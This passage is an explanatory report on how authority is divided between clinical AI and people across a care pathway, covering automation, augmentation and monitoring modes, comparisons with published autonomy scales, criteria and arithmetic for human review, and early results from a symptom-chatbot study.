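# Automation, augmentation and monitoring in clinical AI: who holds authority at each step of a care pathway

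## What authority means when AI takes part in care

Clinical AI is software that does part of the reasoning in health care. It reads scans, estimates risks, drafts notes and answers patients' questions, and newer "agentic" products carry out a series of steps on their own. On some tasks the software replaces a person's judgement, on others it gives a clinician or a patient something to weigh, and occasionally it only observes how clinicians decide and gives them feedback later. The AI's authority is its share of a decision. That share affects who can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient, and it can change from one step of care to the next, even within a single product.

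Suppose a man has intermittent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. At home he wears an adhesive patch that records his heartbeat, and software picks out the stretches that look abnormal. His clinic's software sorts these by urgency and sends his doctor a summary, while an automated message asks him how he feels and whether he has taken his tablets. If the situation looks dangerous, another program prepares a request to the ambulance service, which uses its own AI to assign crews. Who decides that the rhythm is abnormal, that it is urgent, and that an ambulance should leave? A doctor may be thinking about the case at some of these points, but at others nobody may look at it until the next day.

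### Pathways, components and authority

A care pathway is the sequence of steps a patient goes through, from the first risk or symptom to long-term follow-up. The man's pathway includes the visit when a doctor first noticed the irregular pulse, the choice of medicine, the months with the patch and whatever follows an alarm. A component is one AI model or agent that does one identifiable task along the way. The product his clinic bought may contain three or four components, so the question of whether the product is autonomous has no single answer. The component that records and filters the signal may run with nobody watching, while the one that judges urgency only advises a doctor.

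Authority is different from ability. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of human–robot collaboration in medicine, recommends describing a system along four lines: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. The last of these, authority, can vary independently of the other three. A program that reads heart tracings better than most doctors has no authority over anyone's treatment if the hospital uses it only to audit old readings. But if a crude rule books a follow-up visit whenever a test result crosses a threshold, it has complete authority over that small decision.

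Clinicians see themselves as still responsible for the tasks they hand over to AI. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 health professionals in Germany and identified five themes, one of which was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". The participants expected less routine paperwork and better coordination, but also more supervision and mental effort. They had volunteered for the study and were largely describing what they expected of agentic systems, so the interviews are better evidence of where clinicians see a problem than of how large it will be.

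### The three modes

In April 2026, researchers at Bern University Hospital, the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and several other institutions proposed the Clinical Skill-Mix, a framework that divides authority into three modes.

In automation, the AI replaces a person's thinking at a given step, and people check its work afterwards, if at all. For example, IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2022) classifies it as full automation.

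In augmentation, a person keeps the lead and considers the AI's output as one input among others. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), an article on European data-protection law, describes one such tool, which classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The health professional examines both the classification and the original picture before making a diagnosis.

In monitoring, the AI observes how people reason and gives feedback for quality control or learning, without directly influencing the decision at hand. For instance, software might compare radiologists' signed reports with later biopsy results and send each radiologist a monthly summary.

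Hospitals ordinarily use "monitoring" to mean watching a patient's signs or symptoms over time. Calling that clinical task "patient surveillance" helps avoid confusion with the monitoring mode. Like any other task, it can be done in any of the three modes. The man's patch does it in automation mode, because no person looks at the signal as it comes in. If a nurse watched the trace on a screen while software highlighted suspicious beats, the task would be in augmentation mode. In monitoring mode, software would analyze how the nurse responded to the trace and later show her which episodes she had missed.

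The framework's developers do not fully separate the two senses. They describe an agent that retrieves laboratory values and clinical notes as working in monitoring mode, on the grounds that people can still correct its errors later. This is hard to defend by their own definition, because the values it retrieves feed directly into the current decision, and the doctor may never see a value it fails to retrieve. Such an agent is automating data collection. Other vocabularies add to the confusion. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022) covers US billing codes in which "augmentative" is the middle term between "assistive" and "autonomous", so it has a narrower meaning than "augmentation" does here.

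Automation and augmentation differ mostly in when a person thinks about the case. Suppose software proposes a prescription, and a doctor reads it, understands the reason for it and signs it before the pharmacy acts. The doctor has given case-specific approval, which is informed consent to one particular action before anyone carries it out, so this is augmentation. If the doctor instead checks a sample of last week's prescriptions, that is retrospective review. The software automated those prescriptions, even if the doctor finds every one of them sound.

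Many products fall between these cases. The Skill-Mix framework models how AI agents, doctors and patients decide, but only its model of the AI agent includes requests for confirmation. The agent makes such a request when its confidence falls below a threshold or when an action exceeds its permission. Passing a case to a person for either reason is called escalation. If a component requests confirmation every time, the decision stays with the person, provided they actually consider it. A component that does so only when its confidence is below the threshold has automated every decision above it, including those where its confidence is misplaced. "Human in the loop" accurately describes the first arrangement but is misleading for the second, though vendors could use the phrase for both.

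The framework's developers want every task that a component performs to have an explicit mode. Declaring the mode identifies who is accountable and tells the user whether to reason along with the software or supervise it. The developers add that the label does not settle what happens in use, because screen layout, the way the software expresses confidence and when in the working day an output arrives can all change how much weight people give it. Declared authority, the mode written down for a component, can therefore differ from effective authority, the share of the decision that the component has in practice. If a doctor with forty patients to see accepts each suggested diagnosis within seconds, a tool declared as augmentation is operating almost as automation.

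### Recipients, phases and settings

Whether anyone can check an AI's output depends partly on who or what receives it. The Skill-Mix framework groups components by four kinds of recipient. Provider-facing components send their output to a health professional, and patient-facing components send it to the patient. Encounter-facing components support the conversation between the two, as when a doctor and patient look at a chart of treatment options together. Ecosystem-level components send their output to other software or to a recipient with no clinical reasoning of its own, such as a record system or an ambulance service.

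A cardiologist who receives a wrong classification can compare it with the tracing, but a patient usually cannot. The patient does know things the cardiologist does not, such as how the last hour felt, which side effects are tolerable and who is at home to help, so the framework treats patients as decision-makers with reasoning of their own. Its developers acknowledge that this view of patients as independent comes from modern Western medical ethics, and that in many places the family decides. In those cases, they would apply the patient model to the family. A record system has no comparable check. It stores a wrong entry the same way as a right one, and the entry stays there until a person or another program relies on it.

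The care phase is the stage of illness at which a task occurs. The framework has seven phases, which bowel cancer can illustrate. Someone with a family history of the disease is in the at-risk identification phase. A screening test that finds a growth before symptoms appear is part of pre-symptomatic detection, and the biopsy and scans that follow are the diagnostic work-up. Next come treatment planning, post-treatment care while the patient recovers from surgery, and follow-up with regular checks for recurrence. The seventh phase is coping support, for people who live with lasting effects or with a disease that doctors cannot cure. Patients can be in several phases at once. For example, someone being treated for one condition may also be having tests for a complication of it.

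The framework counts twelve care settings, among them the home, the emergency department, the hospital ward, the intensive care unit and the rehabilitation facility. *Clinical Skill-Mix Dimensions*, an undated earlier version on the project's website, also split each of twelve locations into one with limited resources and one with rich resources. The 2026 list leaves out that split, which seems a loss where authority is concerned, because a component can escalate to a person only if one is available. At three in the morning, a nurse is within a few steps in an intensive care unit but not in a patient's bedroom.

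Phase and setting together also determine how long a case may go without a clinician thinking about it. Clinicians see patients only at intervals, though the illness continues between visits, and the framework's developers point out that an AI agent could keep working in those gaps. Augmentation works less well then than during a visit, because its output has to wait until somebody reads it.

### Where AI enters a person's reasoning

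The same mode can have quite different effects depending on which part of a person's thinking the AI takes over or assists. The framework has seven points where AI can enter that thinking. They are based on the psychological theory that people judge by fast pattern recognition (System I) and by slow, explicit analysis (System II), and can also step back and question the result.

| Point of entry | What a clinician does there | What a patient does there | What AI might do for a clinician whose patient is breathless |
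|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Gathers history, findings and test results | Receives health information | Transcribe the conversation and retrieve old scans |
| Data processing | Picks out what is relevant | Relates the information to their own life | Condense ten years of notes into a page |
| Hypothesis | Lists possible explanations | Comes to understand the condition | Propose a list of possible diagnoses |
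| Intuition (System I) | Recognises a familiar pattern | Compares it with earlier illness | Flag an X-ray that resembles heart failure |
| Analysis (System II) | Tests each explanation against the evidence | Weighs the options | Set out the findings for and against each diagnosis |
| Reflection | Asks how certain the conclusion is and what an error would cost | Asks how sure they are of the choice | Warn that a blood test does not fit the diagnosis |
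| Action | Orders, prescribes or refers | States a preference | Draft the referral, or send it |

In practice, clinicians depart from the order in this table. They loop back when a finding does not fit, and experts skip steps. For example, an emergency physician who recognises a major heart attack on a tracing acts without deliberating. The order is still useful because an error at data intake or data processing spreads into every later step. If a summary of the notes leaves out a drug allergy, a doctor can reason flawlessly from the summary and still prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. This is a reason to be wary of assuming that automating data handling is harmless.

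An experienced doctor's intuition that a patient looks ill arises without effort, but software cannot insert its pattern recognition into that process. It can only display a result, which the doctor then has to read and evaluate deliberately. The developers conclude that even an instant prediction adds to a clinician's mental load. This follows from their model of the mind and is plausible for a tool that advises. A tool in automation mode could reduce the load, because the doctor would no longer make that judgement.

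### Where the framework comes from, and how firm it is

The idea of dividing a job into functions before asking how far to automate it comes from engineering psychology. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated what a machine does from how much of it the machine does. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each. They proposed that designers judge an arrangement first by its effects on human performance, and then by matters such as the automation's reliability and the harm its decisions and actions could cause. They put human performance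 first because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work, even when it is meant only to replace them.

The Skill-Mix framework has the same two-part structure as the earlier model. Its seven points of entry divide that model's four functions more finely and add reflection, which has no obvious counterpart among the four. But it has only three modes, whereas the earlier model had a continuum. For example, a tool that shows a doctor ten possible diagnoses and a tool that shows only one, with a button to accept it, both count as augmentation, though the second steers the doctor a good deal more.

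It may also inherit a weakness. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of types and levels of automation built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agreed that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real life. They wanted research to move from artificial laboratory situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. A hospital ward is surely such an environment. Staffing and habit will shape how a nurse responds to an alert, and a diagram of the nurse's reasoning captures little of either.

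Another difficulty is that the word *share* suggests a task can be divided and the pieces given out, which is true of some tasks. But *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (2025), a paper on decision systems for clinical use, points to later work in robotics on people and machines that carry out a single step jointly. In a decision, the two exchange information, and each may revise its view in light of the other's. When a doctor changes her mind after reading a suggestion, checks a detail and then settles on a third diagnosis, nobody can say what percentage of the decision was the software's. The three modes can still be applied tolerably well to such cases because they depend on who did the thinking and when, not on a percentage.

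The framework is a proposal that its developers assembled from theories of cognition and a review of twelve existing frameworks. They say it still needs prospective testing on specific clinical AI systems to find out whether it is useful in practice. They also ask for a wider range of contributors and for adaptation to national conditions. There is no evidence so far that hospitals that assign modes in this way harm fewer patients than hospitals that do not.

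One of their stronger claims deserves some caution. They treat each combination of condition, phase, setting, task, professional role, recipient, point of entry and mode as a separate competency, and hold that success in one gives minimal evidence about another. With 1,918 conditions, 7 phases, 12 settings, 58 tasks and 86 roles, there are about 800 million clinical combinations. The 84 ways for AI to take part bring the total to some 67 billion, many of them clinically meaningless. That total depends heavily on how finely the lists are divided. The earlier version on the website, with 98 conditions, 20 skills and 5 roles, gives fewer than 3 million. The count also doesn't measure how much two neighbouring combinations have in common. If a rhythm classifier works for cardiologists, that is probably some evidence about how it will work for general practitioners, but how much has to be measured.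 Still, a good result for a tool that advises specialists in a hospital does not justify letting the same tool act alone in a patient's home.

The framework's developers concentrated on provider-facing uses and worked out a parallel model for patients, but left encounter-facing and ecosystem-level uses largely to future work. They have not yet adapted the seven points of entry to ecosystem-level components, since a record system or a dispatch service has no reasoning for the AI to enter. Yet these components can change a medication record or send an ambulance, sometimes before any clinician has seen the case.

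## Dividing a care pathway into tasks and choosing a mode for each

In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) set out four steps for assigning authority in hospitals that use generative AI (software that writes text such as notes and treatment suggestions). First, the hospital splits the workflow into separate tasks. Second, it gives each task a provisional tier based on clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, urgency, and how much the task relies on a physician's grasp of context. Third, it looks for triggers that call for stricter review: severe harm if the output is wrong, an action that is urgent or hard to undo, uncertainty or disagreement with the clinician, and a decision that algorithmic bias could distort. Fourth, it decides who may act on the output, who must supervise or sign, and when a second person must check it.

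A physician who sees one patient at a time can rarely tell that a tool underrates the symptoms of a whole group. Pan and colleagues therefore want the institution to prepare for the bias trigger by naming the risky contexts in advance, using local test results and known gaps in performance between groups.

### Declaring each task

A task should be small enough that one mode fits all of it. "Manage patients' messages" is too large because it includes reading, ranking, answering and sending. "Draft a reply to a question about a side effect" is about right. Splitting a task makes sense wherever the output goes to a different recipient or a different person could stop a mistake.

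The Skill-Mix framework, presented in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026), has eight entries for each task: the task itself, condition, phase, setting, professional role, recipient, point of entry and mode. Several can come from existing lists. The condition can be a three-character code from a standard disease classification, such as I21 for a heart attack, or a complaint such as chest pain, since patients arrive with symptoms before they have a diagnosis. The professional role is that of the health worker whose reasoning the component supports. This entry matters because a tool tested against specialists may serve a community health worker badly. For the task, the framework uses a list of physician competencies, but some of the headings, such as professionalism, don't describe anything software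 does, so a plain phrase with a verb and an object is usually clearer.

Two further entries are worth adding, the time horizon and the limits on where the component may work. Safavi-Naini and colleagues want designers to specify the time horizon because an alert about the next minute requires very different reasoning from a plan for the next year. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, calls the limits the clinical operating domain. They cover the category of patient, the type of scan or other input, the scope of the procedure, any contraindications and the period in which staff can still reverse the action. For example, a limit that is safe for adults may be too wide for children, who move more during scans and have changing teeth.

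Message software shows why the mode should be chosen for each task. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders, describes inbox tools that route patients' messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send them. Suppose a general practice buys such a tool for its patients with high blood pressure. The tool's five tasks share the same condition, phase (follow-up) and setting (a clinic), but their other entries differ.

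| Task | Professional role | Recipient | Point of entry | Mode, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank incoming messages by urgency | Nurse | Provider-facing | Intuition | Automation: a message at the bottom of the list waits unread |
| Summarise recent readings and medicines | Doctor | Provider-facing | Data processing | Automation: the doctor reads the summary and not the record behind it |
| Draft a reply about a possible side effect | Doctor | Provider-facing | Action | Augmentation: the doctor considers the case, edits the draft and sends it |
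| Send appointment times and reminders | Receptionist | Patient-facing | Action | Automation: nobody reads the message first |
| Compare last month's replies with what happened to the patients | Doctor | Provider-facing | Reflection | Monitoring: the feedback arrives after the decisions |

The vendor could truthfully tell the practice that a doctor approves every clinical reply. That statement applies to only one row, but the practice could easily take it as a description of the whole product. Careful editing by the doctor can't help a patient whose chest pain the software has ranked below forty requests for repeat prescriptions.

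The practice can also change a task's mode without changing the product. If it starts sending replies about side effects automatically, the drafting software stays the same but the task moves from augmentation to automation. The task then needs stronger evidence, because no doctor will correct a draft that is too reassuring or misses a warning sign.

The mode can even vary from patient to patient. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that the same algorithm act alone on some cases and support clinicians on others, according to defined criteria. Sorting the cases then becomes a separate task, which should be listed as automation. If the software wrongly sorts a case into the group it handles alone, no clinician sees the case to correct the mistake.

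A declaration should also state when it stops applying. Pan and colleagues move a task to a stricter tier if the patient is unstable, the input data are incomplete, the case falls outside the tool's validated use, the recommendation affects a vulnerable group, or an error would be hard to reverse. For the message tool, that might mean switching off automatic reminders for anyone who has just left hospital.

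### How the modes compare with other scales

Hospitals will meet other ways of describing authority in research, contracts and bills. Most of them are ladders, with more autonomy on each rung.

Liu and Liu propose five levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. They classify a task together with the action it leads to, in the workflow where the software runs. The level depends mainly on whether the software has authority to carry out the action and whether a person has authorised that action for the particular case. At A0 the software informs, and at A1 it advises. At A2 it also prepares a ready-to-run action, such as a completed order, but a person must give explicit and informed approval before release. At A3 it acts within set bounds without approval for each case. A4 is adaptive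 autonomous management.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which assesses digital health products in the United States, published four levels of automation after holding a workshop in November 2025. It illustrates them with blood-pressure medicine. At Level 1, a device displays the trend in a patient's readings, and the clinician decides what to do. At Level 2, the software recommends a change, which the clinician must approve. At Level 3, the software uses an approved algorithm to tell patients to change their dose, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. At Level 4, the software starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight. PHTI places most commercial products at Levels 1 and 2, knows of only limited use at Level 3 and calls Level 4 hypothetical.

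The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, the guidance for wording US billing codes, classifies software by its output. Software is assistive if it provides relevant data without deriving a score or classification, augmentative if it derives one, and autonomous if it also interprets the result on its own. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the physician has a reasonable chance to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software begins the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

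The table below takes the treatment decision as the task. The matches are approximate, because the scales measure somewhat different things.

| Arrangement | Mode | Liu and Liu | PHTI | US billing class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software studies past decisions and gives clinicians feedback | Monitoring | None | None | None |
| Software displays information | Augmentation | A0 | Level 1 | Assistive, or augmentative if it derives a score |
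| Software recommends a treatment, and the clinician writes the order | Augmentation | A1 | Level 2 | Autonomous Level I |
| Software prepares the order, and the clinician releases it | Augmentation if the clinician considers the case; otherwise automation in effect | A2 | Level 2 | Autonomous Level I |
| Software announces an action and proceeds unless someone objects | Automation | A3 | Level 3 | Autonomous Level II |
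| Software acts within limits, and clinicians oversee the results | Automation | A3 | Level 3 | Autonomous Level III |
| Software manages treatment over time and adapts it | Automation | A4 | Level 4 if no clinician oversees it | Autonomous Level III, which still requires oversight |

These scales have no level for monitoring. They rank software by what it contributes to a decision or may do without permission, and software in monitoring mode contributes nothing to the decision at hand. Placing it below A0, as the safest level, would be wrong, because an incorrect monthly report that a doctor prescribes too cautiously may lead her to change how she treats hundreds of later patients. Shujaat's six levels for dentistry also omit monitoring, as do the three levels for medical agents that Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. A hospital that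 lists its AI by one of these scales will need a separate entry for monitoring software, or it may leave that software out.

An order that software prepares and a person releases is hard to classify. It counts as augmentation only if the doctor considers the case first, and a finished order makes it easier to skip that step. When the software only gives advice, the doctor still has to enter the drug and dose, which gives her a moment to reconsider. With a finished order, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing may take several minutes. Liu and Liu's scale is more useful here than PHTI's, which puts advice and prepared orders on the same level. A hospital could record the task as "augmentation, A2" and specify what the doctor must examine before release. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that draft legislation in Utah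 has a comparable standard for meaningful review, under which a licensed provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual".

Approval also covers only the orders that the software prepares. If the software misses a patient who needs a higher dose, the doctor has no order to release, and the omission may go unnoticed. The software has then made the decision for that patient alone, even though a doctor signed every order it prepared.

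The billing class called autonomous Level I is augmentation, because a physician must judge every recommendation. It is the most misleading match because its name suggests that no doctor takes part. In the guidance, "automatically" refers to how the algorithm gets from input to output, so a hospital can't infer from the class who decides. Level II can mislead in the opposite direction, because a physician can stop the action. If the alert arrives during an operation and nobody reads it, the action goes ahead. Silence is not case-specific approval, so the mode is automation.

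The panel that maintains the codes revised these classes in May 2026. *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, from the AMA, explains that applicants had trouble telling assistive from augmentative software, and that physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret an output themselves. The revision added definitions and replaced the word "machine" with "software output(s)". Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a commentary site, argues that the three categories are still unstable because they combine several ways of classifying, so even a simple decision tree fails. It proposes replacing them with three neutral classes with mutually exclusive rules. The confusion may matter more for a hospital that uses the labels to decide how much supervision a tool needs than for payment, where a panel examines each application.

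None of the three modes quite fits work that a clinician supervises live. In Shujaat's Level 3, a robot helps to place a dental implant along a path the dentist has approved, while the dentist watches and can stop it at any time. The dentist doesn't make each movement, as in augmentation, but does check the work as it happens, whereas in automation the checks come later. Dividing the task helps somewhat, because planning the path is augmentation and drilling along it is automation with live supervision. The declaration should mention the supervision explicitly, because the dentist's attention may drift and bone removed by mistake is hard to replace.

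Ladders also encourage people to think that higher levels are better. PHTI holds that health care can get the full value of AI in blood-pressure treatment only by moving towards Levels 3 and 4. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. They disagree partly about what care patients would otherwise receive. PHTI's workshop participants had in mind the many patients whose blood pressure nobody is controlling, and who may go untreated if they have to wait for a clinician's approval. That argument for moving up is much weaker where a clinician is readily available.

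### Criteria for choosing

Safavi-Naini and colleagues base the choice between augmentation and automation on whether people can make the necessary knowledge explicit, whether they can reverse the action and whether the task depends on a human relationship. The choice also depends on what information the component can access and how much time is available. Monitoring is an option when feedback can wait, for instance if a hospital wants its doctors to learn from their missed diagnoses without interrupting them during consultations.

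Written guidelines, protocols and diagnostic criteria favour automation, because a hospital can compare what the software did with what the rule required. Expertise that clinicians can't put into words favours augmentation. Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that tasks which depend on such tacit intuition may be unsuitable for automation however well the software performs. This is hard to reconcile with their view that pattern recognition suits automation when developers can collect training data. An eye specialist may be unable to explain fully how she recognises a diseased retina, but software can learn from thousands of photographs that specialists have labelled. For software that learns from examples, verifiability, which Pan and colleagues use in assigning tiers, seems a better test than whether clinicians can explain their reasoning, because it concerns whether people can establish afterwards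 that an answer was right.

**Can anyone undo the action?** For AI that acts physically on patients, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, divide this question into four parts: whether staff can detect the failure, whether they can interrupt it, whether they can reverse or clinically compensate for its effects, and whether the consequences stay within bounds. They argue that competence is necessary for authority, but that the answers to these questions limit how much authority a system may have.

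The same questions apply to prescriptions. Suppose software raises the dose of a blood-pressure tablet. If the patient takes readings at home, they will show whether the pressure falls too low. The clinic can cancel the next dose, and the drug's effect will wear off, but that won't undo the harm if the patient has already fainted and broken a hip. To reduce this risk, the clinic could limit the size of each increase and exclude patients prone to falls. Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm, as when software gives a low priority to someone who is having a stroke.

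Shujaat compares two uses of similar software in dentistry: planning a series of aligners, the removable trays that gradually straighten teeth, and preparing bone for surgery. A dentist can correct a poor aligner plan at a later tray, but nobody can put back bone that a drill has removed. He therefore classifies each function separately rather than the device as a whole.

**Does the task need a human relationship?** Safavi-Naini and colleagues would augment rather than automate a task if its therapeutic purpose depends on human connection, even when software could do it. Telling someone that their cancer has returned clearly depends on that connection, while booking the next scan does not. Psychotherapy is more disputed. Participants in PHTI's workshop pointed out that a patient's realistic alternative to a purpose-built chatbot may be an unskilled therapist, a consumer chatbot or no care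 at all. Studies have also found that mental health chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term. Together, these points are a reasonable argument for offering a chatbot to someone on a long waiting list, but not for replacing therapists a clinic already has.

**What information does the component receive?** A nurse on a home visit may notice that a man pauses for breath between words, that his ankles have swollen and that his tablets are still in their packet. An AI component that receives only his blood-pressure readings has none of this information, and improving the model won't supply it. One way to check for such gaps is to list everything a competent clinician would use for the task and mark what reaches the component. If something important is missing, the hospital can supply it, restrict the component to cases where it doesn't matter, or leave the decision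 to a person who has it.

Urgency can count for or against automation. An implanted defibrillator gives a shock without anyone's approval because the patient could die before a cardiologist answered. Pan and colleagues, however, include time-critical consequences among the reasons for keeping a task with a physician. Their rule is sensible for text-generating software in a hospital with doctors nearby, but it would be dangerous for the defibrillator. The choice should depend on how the harm from waiting for a person compares with the harm from acting wrongly without one. When a person can't realistically respond in time, calling the task augmentation hides the fact that the software decides.

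These criteria can conflict. Much of chemotherapy dosing follows written formulas, which favours automation, but Pan and colleagues put it in Tier 0, their strictest, where software may provide information or options but has no way to act. In their example, a dose looks plausible but may not reflect the patient's failing kidneys, a recent adjustment or the local protocol, and the harm could be irreversible. Averaging the criteria would be a mistake, because a high score for written knowledge can't compensate for that risk.

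The tasks of a single generative tool can fall into different tiers. Drafting a note and summarising test results are in Tier 1, where a clinician checks the text. Suggesting possible diagnoses and flagging drug interactions are in Tier 2, where a clinician must also apply their own reasoning and explicitly accept the output. In Tier 3, software may schedule routine follow-up or help rank stable outpatient referrals under fixed rules, with audits and escalation. These assignments are examples for hospitals to adapt, and they are drawn from the literature, not from a trial or a formal consensus.

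*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* grades potential harm on four levels. R0 covers administrative errors, R1 misinformation to patients, R2 errors that may influence a clinical decision, and R3 errors that may cause immediate harm. Decision support stays in R2 even when a clinician signs off, which is sensible because a clinician can sign off without noticing a mistake.

### Does deliberation always require a person?

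Safavi-Naini and colleagues offer a quick way to choose a mode, based on the psychology of reasoning. Tasks that rely on recognising familiar patterns suit automation, while those that involve deliberating over new situations, competing values or a patient's preferences need augmentation.

This rule no longer describes what AI can do, since AI now does well on very hard diagnostic cases that require careful weighing of evidence. It also groups together tasks that have little in common. Working out which of six drugs is causing a rash can take long deliberation but is mostly a question of fact, whereas deciding whether a frail patient should have another operation depends partly on what the patient wants from their remaining time.

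Safavi-Naini and colleagues think that moral judgement and accountability must remain with people, and this reason is stronger than the shortcut based on it. For the man with atrial fibrillation, an anticoagulant would lower the risk of stroke but raise the risk of serious bleeding. Software might estimate both risks better than his doctor, but a better estimate doesn't determine how much bleeding risk he should accept. Another man with the same risks could reasonably choose differently. Estimating the risks and choosing the treatment are therefore separate tasks. The clinic might automate the estimate, but the patient should make the choice, with the doctor's help.

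Pattern recognition can involve values as well. Software that reads screening images needs a cut-off, and moving it to miss fewer cancers causes more false alarms. Someone chooses the cut-off once, for every patient, before the software runs. This may be acceptable in a screening programme that sets its cut-off openly and offers everyone the same test. It is less acceptable when patients differ widely in what they want and have no chance to say so.

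Accountability is a weaker reason to have a person approve every case. Pan and colleagues would hold each party accountable for what it controls: physicians for judgements about individual cases, institutions for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations. On that view, a hospital could answer for an automated task as long as it could check the work and stop it. But it would be unfair to hold a doctor responsible for decisions she had no chance to consider.

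If two well-informed people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do, the person whose life the decision affects should have a say before anyone acts. Otherwise, the choice of mode depends on the practical criteria and on how often the software is wrong. This test is more useful than asking whether a task involves deliberation.

### When prior review is worth its cost

For a task that software could do alone, a hospital still has to decide whether a person should check each output before it takes effect. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) points out that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should increase with autonomy. Some simple arithmetic can help. It needs five quantities:

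- *e* is the AI's error rate.
- *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn.
- *H* is the average harm from an error.
- *R* is the cost of reviewing one case, in the same units as *H*.

Review prevents *ec* errors per case, on average. But reviewers also make mistakes: they see a correct output in a fraction (1 − *e*) of cases and spoil a share *f* of them. Review therefore pays when

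*H*[*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*] > *R*.

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct outputs. These figures are illustrative, and a hospital would have to measure its own. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, it makes 40 errors per 1,000. Reviewers correct 24 of them and wrongly overturn 9.6 of the 960 correct outputs, so review prevents a net 14.4 errors. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, reviewers correct 6 of its 10 errors but wrongly overturn 9.9 correct outputs. Review then adds a net 3.9 errors per 1,000 cases and also takes up reviewers' time.

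The break-even error rate is *f*/(*c* + *f*), or about 1.6% with these numbers. Below that rate, review does more harm than good even if it takes no time. At higher rates, the time spent on review also matters. At an error rate of 4%, a two-minute review is worthwhile only if the average error does harm equivalent to more than about 139 minutes of a clinician's time. Most prescribing errors that injure someone would easily do that much harm, but a misspelt appointment reminder would not.

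The formula assumes that the errors reviewers catch and the errors they introduce are equally harmful, which is often untrue. Suppose the AI's errors are missed cancers, the reviewers' errors are unnecessary repeat scans, and a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers catch 6 cancers, equivalent in harm to 60 unnecessary scans, and cause 9.9 unnecessary scans. Review is then beneficial after all, provided that *R*, the burden of reviewing, is less than the difference. A hospital should estimate the two kinds of harm separately whenever they differ much. It should also include delay in *R*, because a patient may get worse while an output waits for a reviewer.

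A favourable result for unreviewed software doesn't show that the hospital should use it, because the formula only compares the software with and without review. A clinician working without the software might do better than either. Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted hospitals to compare AI with the care patients receive locally, since only about half of patients get the care that guidelines recommend. They also discussed requiring more evidence at higher levels of automation. A retrospective check of clinical appropriateness might be enough for an assistive tool, but a tool that starts treatment independently might need prospective monitoring and explicit safety limits.

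A hospital can also review only the cases that the AI flags as uncertain. Suppose the AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and flags 200 cases, which include 30 of the errors. If the same reviewers check only the flagged cases, they correct 18 errors and introduce 1.7 new ones, a net reduction of 16.3. Checking every case gives a net reduction of 14.4 and takes five times the work. The advantage of selective review depends on how well the flags identify likely errors. If the AI flagged 200 cases at random, they would contain about 8 errors, and checking them would give a net reduction of only 2.9.

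## First contact, screening and diagnosis

This arithmetic depends on an error rate, and software can have a much higher error rate when a person uses it than when it works alone. The difference matters from the first step of a care pathway, when someone at home with a bad headache asks a chatbot what to do.

### Chatbots and the decision to seek care

A patient-facing symptom-checking chatbot tells users what might be wrong and whether to rest, see a general practitioner or call an ambulance. Formally this is augmentation, even though no clinician takes part, because the advice is one input to the patient's decision.

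In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this arrangement works. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of medical problems that could arise at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

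The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition while talking with a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
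| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

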